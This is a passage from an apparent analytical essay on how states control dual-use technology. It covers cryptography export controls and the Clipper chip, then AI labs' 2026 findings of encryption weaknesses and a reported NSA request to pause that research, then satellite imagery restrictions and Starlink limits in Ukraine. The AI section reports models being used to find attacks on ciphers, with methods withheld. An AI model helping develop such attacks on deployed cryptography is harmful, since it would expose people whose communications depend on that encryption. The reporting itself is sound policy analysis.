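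In a toy example of RSA, the recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, divides by 33 and recovers the 4 as the remainder. The recipient used the two primes to find the private exponent, choosing 7 because 3 times 7 is 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. An eavesdropper who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can therefore find the 7 too. Real keys use products hundreds of digits long, far too long to factor with the methods of the 1970s.

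Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had found essentially the same system in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but the secrecy did not stop the MIT group from finding it independently.

When foreigners use good encryption, the NSA cannot read the messages it intercepts. Open research on breaking ciphers also hurts the agency, because a foreign ministry that learns its cipher is flawed will replace it. Public-key cryptography threatened to make the NSA's work much harder, because the difficulty of distributing keys had mostly limited strong encryption to governments, armies and banks.

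The first public dispute was over the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a traditional cipher that IBM had designed for banks and other civilian users. The National Bureau of Standards published a draft in March 1975. The NSA had persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough, although an earlier IBM cipher used 128 bits. Diffie and Hellman objected that a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try every 56-bit key in about 20 hours. They estimated that it would cost about $20 million, which a large intelligence agency could afford. But the NSA had not simply sabotaged the design, since DES resisted a method of attack that IBM and the NSA had known about all along and that academic researchers published only in 1990.

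### The 1977 letter, the secrecy orders and voluntary review

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, to warn that its members might be breaking arms export law. The rules treated cryptographic equipment and related technical data as munitions, and foreigners read the society's journals and attended its conferences. Meyer did not mention that he worked for the NSA, but a journalist soon discovered it. The agency said he had written on his own initiative, and the Senate's intelligence committee later agreed.

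The letter alarmed universities anyway. MIT held back copies of the RSA paper, which thousands of magazine readers had requested, while its lawyers studied the rules. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyer had warned that the university might not be able to protect the students. Nobody was prosecuted. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that requiring researchers to get a licence before sharing their ideas would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

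The agency meanwhile tried to control cryptography through patent law. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant not to disclose an invention if a defence agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. In April 1978 the office sent secrecy orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and to Carl Nicolai, who had invented a cheap voice scrambler with three partners in Seattle. Disobeying could mean two years in prison. The government withdrew Davida's order in June, after his university protested publicly, and Nicolai's in October. Secrecy orders also applied only to patent applicants, so they could not stop a researcher who published without applying for a patent.

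Bobby Inman, the NSA's director since 1977, then tried persuasion. In 1979 he argued publicly that open work on cryptography could damage national security, and the American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a group to look for a compromise. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication and could refuse any changes it asked for. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the arrangement unnecessary and a threat to academic freedom, but many researchers took part.

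The NSA had also tried to influence research by funding it. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that the NSA wanted to pay for part of his research, and he objected because he feared that the agency would classify the results.

Voluntary review lasted as long as the NSA asked for little. In 1989 Xerox sent the agency a paper by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's, describing fast new ciphers for ordinary computers. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, but somebody gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, and the agency had no remedy.

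### Export limits and the arithmetic of key length

By 1992 software companies were selling encryption, and the State Department issued their export licences on the NSA's advice. That year the government agreed to approve software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. American companies such as Netscape, which made an early web browser, therefore sold weaker encryption abroad than at home.

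Each bit of a key is 0 or 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit cipher has 2⁴⁰ keys, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit cipher has 2⁵⁶, about 72 quadrillion, so searching them all takes 65,536 times as long. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the 40-bit key of a Netscape session in eight days, mostly using idle workstations.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, won a public contest by finding a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. Its machine, built for less than $250,000, tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. The table shows how long a machine of that speed would need to try every key of a given length.

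| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

These figures apply to ciphers for which trying every key is the best attack. RSA keys must be much longer to give the same security, because factoring is faster than trying every key.

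Justice Department officials had been telling Congress that messages encrypted with 56-bit keys took too long to break to be of use to the police. The machine made it hard to believe that the NSA, with its far larger budget, was that slow. It also exposed a flaw in the export policy. A cap on key length that lets the state read messages also lets anyone else who can afford the search read them, and computers got cheaper every year.

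### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip was an attempt to solve this problem. The White House announced it in April 1993, after AT&T had planned to sell a telephone with DES encryption. The NSA had designed the chip around a secret cipher, Skipjack, whose 80-bit keys were too long for criminals and foreign spies to find by trying every possibility. The government could read the traffic because it would hold a copy of each chip's key.

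Every chip had its own permanent key. The government would split a copy of that key in two and give one half to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, and the other to an office in the Treasury. For each call, the two telephones set up a temporary key, and the chip transmitted that key in a short block of data, encrypted with its permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves of the permanent key, recover the temporary one and listen to the call.

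In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the NSA's strong cipher without giving the police a way in. The receiving chip checked that the block was genuine with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could send random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average on the device Blaze tested.

Clipper had worse problems than this. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held, and American critics objected to the government storing keys to private conversations. Using the chip was also voluntary, so the people the police most wanted to wiretap could buy other phones. Few outside government bought it. By 1996 the administration had turned to schemes in which private companies would hold the keys, and these did no better.

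With Clipper, the government wanted to keep the public from using encryption that the state could not read. It already had encryption for its own use in the NSA's Skipjack. Its demand was therefore for denial, although the purpose was to preserve the state's access to messages.

### Why control receded by 2000

In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over the licensing of commercial encryption, let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. People who published encryption source code on the internet only had to notify the government.

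The courts were part of the reason. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written a cipher called Snuffle, and in 1992 the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. That September it withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did, so the case left no binding precedent. A judge in Washington had rejected a similar challenge in 1996.

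The controls were already legally doubtful, and foreign supply made them pointless too. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. Many used ciphers as strong as those American companies were barred from exporting. The companies could argue that the rules lost them customers without keeping strong encryption from anyone. Online shopping and banking had also made encryption, once a specialist product, something ordinary businesses needed. A majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls.

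Commercial pressure probably influenced the new rules more than *Bernstein* did. The appeals court had ruled only on source code, while the rules freed the finished products that companies wanted to sell.

Cryptography had more military value in 2000 than in 1977, because armed forces and governments were sending more of their traffic over digital networks and the ability to read it was worth more. The NSA tried for more than twenty years to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, as Leung's model would predict. But the White House also had to consider exporters, voters and the security of American banks, and it gave way. This is awkward for the claim that demand for control rises with military value.

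The agency may also have wanted as much control as before and sought it less openly. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme, costing about $250 million a year, through which the NSA tried to influence the design of commercial encryption products so that it could exploit them. A count of laws and licences alone would leave out this programme and show the agency retreating.

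### The weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026

By 2026 AI companies were doing some of the most productive codebreaking research. In July of that year Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described two attacks that its researchers had found using an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

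More serious findings stayed private. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The conversations had been going on since the summer.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies publicly confirmed that AI companies had told them about new findings that made some of today's encryption less secure, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The agencies said the findings posed no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the affected systems, The Paypers noted in *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

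The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer public-key methods designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. President Trump had already signed an order in June to hasten that change. The NSA had partly reversed its role since the 1970s, when it tried to slow the spread of strong ciphers. It was now urging people to adopt them, while the government worried about the spread of attacks.

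Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, backed the advice late the same day, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

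Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The NSA had briefed the centre.

It is less clear how much damage the weaknesses could do. Two people familiar with the disclosures told the Financial Times that RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites and banking, remained uncompromised (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Both accounts can be true. Like a shorter key, a mathematical weakness reduces the number of steps in an attack, but the number that remains may still be too large for anyone to carry out.

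### The reported request to pause

On 3 December the New York Times reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The parties have not confirmed the request, which is the most contested part of the story. According to Faisal's summary of the report, the NSA made the request weeks earlier and also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a milder version, in which the companies could continue their research through such teams. Unlike a pause, this would limit who learns of discoveries without stopping them.

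VandeHei also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause, but that it is unclear whether all of them did. Neither the NSA nor the companies have publicly confirmed or denied the request. The NSA did not immediately respond when the news agency AFP asked about it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), and the companies did not mention it in their joint statement. Two outlets have reported the request, but no outlet has reported a legal order.

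The evidence on compliance is mixed. In mid-November Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* and Faisal. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The instruction may have been a response to the NSA or a result of OpenAI's own caution.

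Anthropic, however, published four papers on 30 November about a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. If the reported timing is right, this was after the request. Both companies wrote in their joint statement that they "test" their models' cryptographic abilities, and AFP took the present tense as apparent confirmation that the work continues. But a small team reporting to the NSA could be doing those tests, so the wording does not show that the companies refused.

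The NSA's leverage in this episode resembles what it had under voluntary review in the 1980s. As far as anyone has reported, the companies could legally refuse, but they depend on the government in other ways, and the NSA reviews some of their unreleased models.

### Whether a pause would help

One argument for a pause is the risk of theft. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, VandeHei reports. The fear is reasonable. Security assessments rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on the research organisation RAND's five-point scale, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. At that level a company can withstand ordinary attacks but remains vulnerable to spies from technically advanced states. A description of an attack on encryption is also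 much easier to steal than a bomb, since it may fit in a short document.

The NSA warned that rivals are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and re-encrypting a message doesn't protect a copy that a rival already has. American and British authorities had set a goal of replacing vulnerable encryption by the start of 2031. According to NSA guidance reported in MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, some equipment will be slow to change because its built-in security features are difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Until the replacement is finished, each new attack gives thieves more messages to read.

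A fairly short pause could allow time for much of this work on the web. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic plan to convert their systems in the first half of 2027. Whitehouse said that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. A pause would have to last much longer to protect military hardware that stays in service for decades.

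The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, set out the opposing case on 4 December in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, and she welcomes closer coordination with security agencies, but she opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research would weaken the grounds for that trust. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the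 subject, but her argument does not depend on it.

OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their joint statement and added that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They have an interest too, because they would have to stop the work.

The disagreement depends mainly on how soon a rival would find the weaknesses without help. If a rival would need years, a pause might let defenders replace most of the old encryption first, but if it would need only months, a pause would leave them knowing less than their attackers. Two precedents support Goldwasser's position. The MIT group needed only four years to repeat what Cocks had done in secret, and OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately within the same few months. The agencies themselves said on 2 December that they expected such AI capabilities to be widely used, including by criminals and adversaries.

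The risk of theft is also a weaker reason to pause the research than it seems. A spy who stole the model, and not just its findings, could repeat the research without the company's safeguards. Stopping the company's researchers would not help prevent that, but better security would. It makes more sense to continue the research and keep the findings within a small group, and the companies have done much of this by restricting access and withholding their methods.

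A small team that coordinated closely with the NSA would also give the agency early knowledge of any new attack, which it could use to read foreign messages. No outlet has reported that the NSA wanted this. Its public advice to switch to post-quantum encryption suggests otherwise, because each system that switches makes such attacks less useful. But switching cannot protect messages that intelligence agencies have already stored, and the NSA has been collecting such messages for longer than most agencies.

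## Commercial satellites: imagery licences and Starlink

Governments cannot easily seize a private satellite in orbit, but they can regulate its operator's offices, staff and antennas on the ground. The United States controls private satellite photography mainly through operating licences. For Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, it has relied on contracts, but the Ukrainian army depended on Starlink before the Pentagon had signed a contract for Ukraine.

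### Shutter control

The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 let American companies sell satellite pictures if they first got a licence from the Commerce Department. The US Code's *Conditions For Operation* (2023) bans companies from running imaging satellites without a licence, even through a subsidiary or affiliate. Leung dates the commercial phase of American aerospace from the same year as the Act.

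According to a fact sheet reproduced by SpaceNews, the Clinton administration said in 1994 that it would apply the law by looking favourably on satellites whose capabilities were already available, or planned, on the world market. In return, companies had to accept that the government could order them to limit what they collected or sold when national security, international obligations or foreign policy was at stake. This power is called shutter control. The US armed forces have their own spy satellites, so they mainly want this power to stop an enemy from buying pictures of US positions.

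Shutter control was legally vulnerable because newspapers and broadcasters used satellite pictures. An order to withhold the pictures looked like prior restraint, which Daniel Bernstein had challenged in the encryption case. The Radio-Television News Directors Association promised to sue the first time the government used the power, according to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*.

### Buying the pictures of Afghanistan

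In October 2001 the Pentagon avoided that lawsuit by paying for exclusive rights to pictures from Ikonos, a satellite that the company Space Imaging had launched in 1999. Ikonos took the sharpest commercial pictures then available, showing details about a metre across. The Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency bought the rights to all Ikonos pictures of the Afghanistan region from 7 October, the day the American bombing began. Space Imaging promised not to "sell, distribute, release, share or provide" them to anyone else.

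The contract cost more than $1.9 million, according to SIGNAL, a magazine on military communications. The Nation's *Their Spy in the Sky* gives at least $2 million a month. UPI (2001) called the arrangement "checkbook shutter control" and put the first deal at more than $1 million. The contract was renewable monthly, so these figures are compatible if the $1.9 million covered the first month. In November the agency extended the contract and kept the pictures from the public until at least 5 January 2002.

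A Pentagon spokeswoman told RCFP, an organisation that defends press freedom, that sole access was meant to help the campaign succeed. Space Imaging's spokesman described the deal as "a sound business transaction". The company was struggling, so it had good reason to accept. News organisations had no government order to challenge. In January 2002, the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* still listed uncertainty over shutter control among the problems the industry needed resolved.

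The purchase worked because there was only one important seller. A second American company, DigitalGlobe, launched a sharper satellite later that October, and the buyer would have to pay each new competitor too. It also can't pay a foreign company to withhold pictures that the company's own government wants published.

### Israel and the 2020 rules

Congress had meanwhile passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment of 1996, which lets the government license American companies to collect or sell pictures of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those available from commercial sources. Officials took this to mean foreign sources, and in 1998 they set the limit at 2 metres, according to a government briefing by Brothers (2020). The figure is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper picture. Pictures of the United States have no such limit, the satellite imagery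 analyst Matt Korda told NPR (2023).

Foreign companies later sold much sharper pictures of Israel, but the American limit stayed at 2 metres. Michael Fradley and Andrea Zerbini, who worked on a project to record endangered archaeological sites in the Middle East, campaigned to change the limit because it was hampering their research (Fradley, 2020, *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*). In July 2020 the Department of Commerce (2020) found that 0.4-metre pictures were "readily and consistently available" from foreign sellers and lowered the limit to 0.4 metres. This increased the number of pixels covering an ordinary car from about two to about fifty.

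In May 2020 the department had applied the same test to imaging satellites in general. Under NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), officials compare a proposed satellite's raw images with those already on the market and assign the satellite to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Who already offers comparable pictures | What the government may impose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sellers outside US licensing, such as foreign companies | Basic licence conditions, with no shutter control |
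| 2 | Only other US-licensed companies | Shutter control as well |
| 3 | Nobody | Shutter control and extra temporary conditions, normally for three years at most |

A foreign competitor's launch may therefore move a company's satellite to a lower tier and free the company from a restriction, even if the satellite hasn't changed. Under the rules, officials must also weigh each condition's burden on the licensee against its benefit to national security (eCFR, 2020).

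The reasoning resembles the case for freeing encryption exports in 2000, when foreign companies already sold comparable products. But an army also cares how soon after an attack it can get a picture, how often it can get another and whether the seller will deal with it at all. An equally sharp foreign picture that arrives three days late is a poor substitute when the army is looking for a parked aircraft. The government was relaxing its rules while satellite pictures were becoming more useful in war, which again does not fit a simple link between a technology's military value and the state's demand to deny it to others.

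### Ukraine's accounts in March 2025

Washington can also cut off a foreign army by no longer sharing satellite images it has already bought. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the mapping agency's successor, ran an online portal that gave Ukraine and other partners access to commercial images. In March 2025, days after President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine quarrelled in the White House, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine and suspended the Ukrainian accounts on the portal. The satellite company Maxar, a major supplier of the images, confirmed the suspension on 7 March.

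The government was managing accounts in its own programme rather than exercising shutter control, and Maxar said its contracts with other customers were unaffected. Ukraine could still try to buy pictures directly or get them from European allies. The United States resumed intelligence sharing on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal.

### Requests during the Iran war

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, satellite companies restricted images of a much larger area. Planet Labs, a Californian company with more than 200 satellites, tightened its limits in stages.

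| Date in 2026 | Planet's limit | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Four-day delay for the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones | Company decision |
| About 9 March | Two-week delay, extended to all of Iran and nearby allied bases | Company decision after consulting experts inside and outside government |
| 4 April | Indefinite hold on pictures taken since 9 March | Government request |

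Planet said in March that no government had directed it to restrict access to its imagery, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Vantor, formerly Maxar, also restricted access and said the same. It kept supplying journalists without a delay, but never with pictures of American or allied forces.

In April Planet changed its explanation, telling customers in an email quoted by The Jerusalem Post that the government had asked all imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold". The company would release pictures case by case if they were critical to a mission or in the public interest. The Pentagon declined to say whether it had made the request, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*.

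By July Planet had restored access to imagery of nearly 800 sites in Iran, while limits remained on imagery of Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the BBC's reporting. In November restrictions still covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), which cites a New York Times opinion video.

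No company or agency has disclosed a shutter-control order in this war. A request may have been enough, since the government is the companies' main customer. A request is also harder to challenge in court than an order, because the company can say it acted voluntarily. For any Tier 1 satellite, a request may have been the only option under the licensing rules.

The security argument for the limits is that Iran could use the pictures to find American forces and check whether its missiles had hit them. A short delay deals with the risk of Iran finding forces, because ships and aircraft move. It does less to stop Iran from checking damage, because a two-week-old picture of a damaged runway can still help an attacker decide whether to strike again.

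Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, thought the April hold would affect what Americans could learn about the war more than the fighting itself. She told Space.com, in *'It probably will start a precedent'*, that the hold seemed to be the first restriction on so large a region. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) reports that journalists had already used satellite pictures to show that a strike, probably American, had badly damaged a school in Minab, Iran. Abdel-Ghani adds that early pictures revealed more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged.

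So officials had reason to want the pictures withheld, both on military grounds and to avoid embarrassment. The military reason is convincing for bases in the Gulf but weaker for Gaza and Lebanon, where American forces are not officially stationed, although Israeli forces are fighting there.

The limits may also fail to stop people from getting the images. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the government's Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily supply pictures of the same places, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). The House Intelligence Committee nevertheless asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, starting with companies that regularly supply the government.

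### What Musk refused in Ukraine in 2022

SpaceX has more direct control over Starlink. A user's dish, or terminal, connects to whichever satellite is passing overhead. SpaceX can use software to set which terminals get service, where they get it and how fast they can move while using it, and it can change these settings during a battle.

Musk made Starlink available in Ukraine in February 2022, after Mykhailo Fedorov, then the country's digital minister, publicly asked him to. By May it was the backbone of the Ukrainian army's communications, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*. SpaceX donated many of the terminals, and governments and private donors bought others. Customers subscribed to an internet service, and the known agreements did not promise coverage for any particular attack.

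The best-known dispute concerns a Ukrainian attempt that September to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea with explosive drone boats. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast, and that the boats lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because that would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account, writing that the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea and that Musk had declined to extend it.

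The Hindustan Times article still says that SpaceX introduced limits around Crimea that autumn and that the boats lost their connections as a result. Isaacson's correction is better evidence on whether Musk ordered a shutdown that night, because Isaacson made the original claim. But Isaacson based the correction on what Musk told him, and it does not establish when SpaceX set the boundary or why nobody had told the Ukrainians where it was.

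There is stronger evidence that Musk withdrew service elsewhere. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that in late September 2022 he had told an engineer to cut coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. At least a hundred terminals lost service, drones lost their connections and an attempt to encircle Russian soldiers in a town stalled, though Ukrainian troops later took it. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong. If the report is right, Musk cut service during a Ukrainian attack, as Isaacson had wrongly accused him of doing off Crimea.

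In September 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not fund the service indefinitely and asked the Pentagon to take over the cost. In October, after the request became public, Musk said the company would continue for free. In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said that SpaceX had never meant Starlink to be used as a weapon and had taken steps to limit its use on drones.

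### The Pentagon's contract and Starshield

In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. It kept the terms secret, but the contract gave American officials a formal relationship with the company that Ukraine's army relied on. Isaacson writes that SpaceX also agreed to sell or license a military service, Starshield, so that the government could decide how it was used. Musk has said he would have activated Starlink over Crimea if the president had ordered it, so he too preferred, at least in principle, to leave such decisions to the government.

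The Space Force awarded a contract for Starshield on 1 September 2023. According to Primary Ignition's *White House Ordered Starshield Limits for Ukraine, Officials Say* (2026), the Space Force's Commercial Satellite Communications Office handles the orders, and customers cannot buy the service through ordinary commercial channels. The article concludes that this gives the executive branch sole control over turning the service on or off. The contract may give it that right, but SpaceX's engineers still operate the network.

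The name Starshield also covers several products. Reuters' *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?* reports that the Pentagon has bought some dedicated Starshield satellites, including a spy constellation. The Starshield communications service adds stronger encryption and its own terminals, but sends its traffic through the ordinary Starlink satellites. Hindustan Times, however, says that the version in Ukraine uses the same receivers as household customers and differs mostly in branding. Either way, Ukraine's messages pass through satellites that SpaceX owns and runs.

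Ukraine received its first Starshield terminals in 2024, after the Biden administration negotiated a deal with Musk to remove limits on service over Russian-occupied areas. Hindustan Times reports that Musk had threatened to turn the service off altogether. The deal gave Ukraine more access, but it was between Washington and SpaceX, and either might later reconsider it.

### Who could connect in 2025 and 2026

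Ukraine's weak position became clear in February 2025, when Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Kyiv for a deal on minerals. Musk denied the report. In March he wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse without Starlink, then promised never to turn it off, no matter how much he disagreed with Ukrainian policy.

Russian forces had obtained terminals and fitted them to attack drones, so early in 2026 SpaceX made the most important change to the terminals, at Ukraine's request. It agreed to a white list, under which only approved terminals work in Ukraine, and Russia lost its access. SpaceX also limited how fast a terminal could move, at first to 72 km/h. A later version restarted any terminal that moved faster than 90 km/h for two minutes, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite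 a 100mph limit* (2026).

SpaceX soon exempted Ukraine's Starshield terminals from the speed limit, so Ukrainian drone units moved to the more expensive Starshield contracts. By summer they were using the terminals to attack Russian supply lines with mid-range drones. The white list had protected Ukrainian cities, but it also sorted terminals by user and type of service, which made it easier to restrict Ukraine's own drones later.

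SpaceX's classification of its customers also affected the Pentagon. Reuters reports that during the Iran war, the company argued that military drones using Starlink at about $5,000 per terminal should be on Starshield, which cost about five times as much.

### The speed limit of October 2026

Overnight on 13 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began losing their connection above about 160 km/h. The limit affected strike drones and the fast interceptors that Ukraine uses against jet-powered Russian attack drones. Ukraine's defence ministry said on 24 October that the restrictions had ended (Ravid, 2026, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*). The restrictions returned in November, and by the end of the month they applied only over Russian-occupied territory. They barely affected stationary terminals or radio-controlled drones at the front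 line.

Nobody has accepted responsibility for the limits. Two American officials and a Western official said that the order came from inside the White House and that Pentagon leaders received a message to slow the service, according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* in The Straits Times. *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Mint, says that Musk ordered the first limit and that Trump asked him to lift it after a backlash.

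The public denials conflict too. Musk said the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that the military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio answered, "We cannot direct a private company." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had issued no directive, and SpaceX told Ukraine there was a technical problem and no restriction. Musk then wrote, "We simply enforced our terms", and said the company had closed a gap that Ukrainian troops used for drone strikes (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*). That is hard to reconcile with his claim that only the government could decide.

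Hindustan Times published an account that could fit both sets of sources. An American government source told the paper that the first limit bypassed the Pentagon and followed neither normal procedure nor a presidential order. The source also said that SpaceX partly restored the service only after the Pentagon sent it a notice of non-compliance. A former official suggested that Musk had acted with the "implicit or explicit" understanding of Trump and his negotiators. If so, there may have been no formal order.

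The motive is also uncertain. Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, but Starshield does not work over Russia, so the limit could not have stopped those attacks directly. It could still have put pressure on Ukraine in that dispute or in the peace talks, where Trump wanted Ukraine to concede more.

### Should a private owner decide?

Many people object that a private owner should not decide whether a military operation goes ahead. A general answers to a government, and an elected government answers to voters, but Musk answered to neither when he judged that an attack on the Russian fleet might start a wider war. A senior American official of the time told Hindustan Times that Musk had become convinced it was his job to prevent a third world war. Governments can misjudge such risks too, but citizens have some means of removing a government that does.

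Defenders of SpaceX usually reply that the company had no contract obliging it to serve these operations. It had sent terminals to help Ukraine communicate, and a donor may limit how its equipment is used, just as suppliers, including AI developers, may set usage policies. American sanctions also restricted services in Crimea. If Ukraine could have required SpaceX to activate coverage there, a foreign government could have forced an American company to take part in an attack on a third country.

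The reply is convincing for Crimea if coverage there had never been on, because Musk was refusing to expand a service, and neither the United States nor Ukraine had bought the right to demand more. The lack of a contract is a weaker excuse for cutting coverage around Kherson. Troops there had made plans that relied on the service, and a company that knows soldiers rely on its network can warn their government before withdrawing it, even if no contract requires it to.

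There was a contract by October 2026, so the reply no longer works in its original form. SpaceX may have had other terms to enforce, and Musk did accuse Ukraine of using the civilian service for lethal attacks. But SpaceX had supplied Starshield for strike drones for months. Units reported each terminal they lost in an attack, and SpaceX then renewed the service with a new dish. If the Pentagon did send a notice of non-compliance, at least one part of the government thought SpaceX had broken its obligations.

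Jim Himes, the incoming Democratic chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, has warned that Congress could withhold money from systems "that the government will not fully control", according to Kyiv Independent's *Incoming Democratic chairman warns US lawmakers could halt SpaceX funding* (2026). For full control, the government would have to control the engineers' settings as well as the contract, perhaps by having its staff approve each change or by running satellites itself.

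This would make decisions about Starshield answerable to American voters, but it would not give Ukraine a say in them. If the order did come from the White House, tighter government control would only have made the limit easier to impose. Ukraine has begun using HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service, for some valuable missions, but the service needs specialist operators. The European Union does not expect its own network, IRIS², before 2029.

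## Spyware: Israel's export licences for Pegasus

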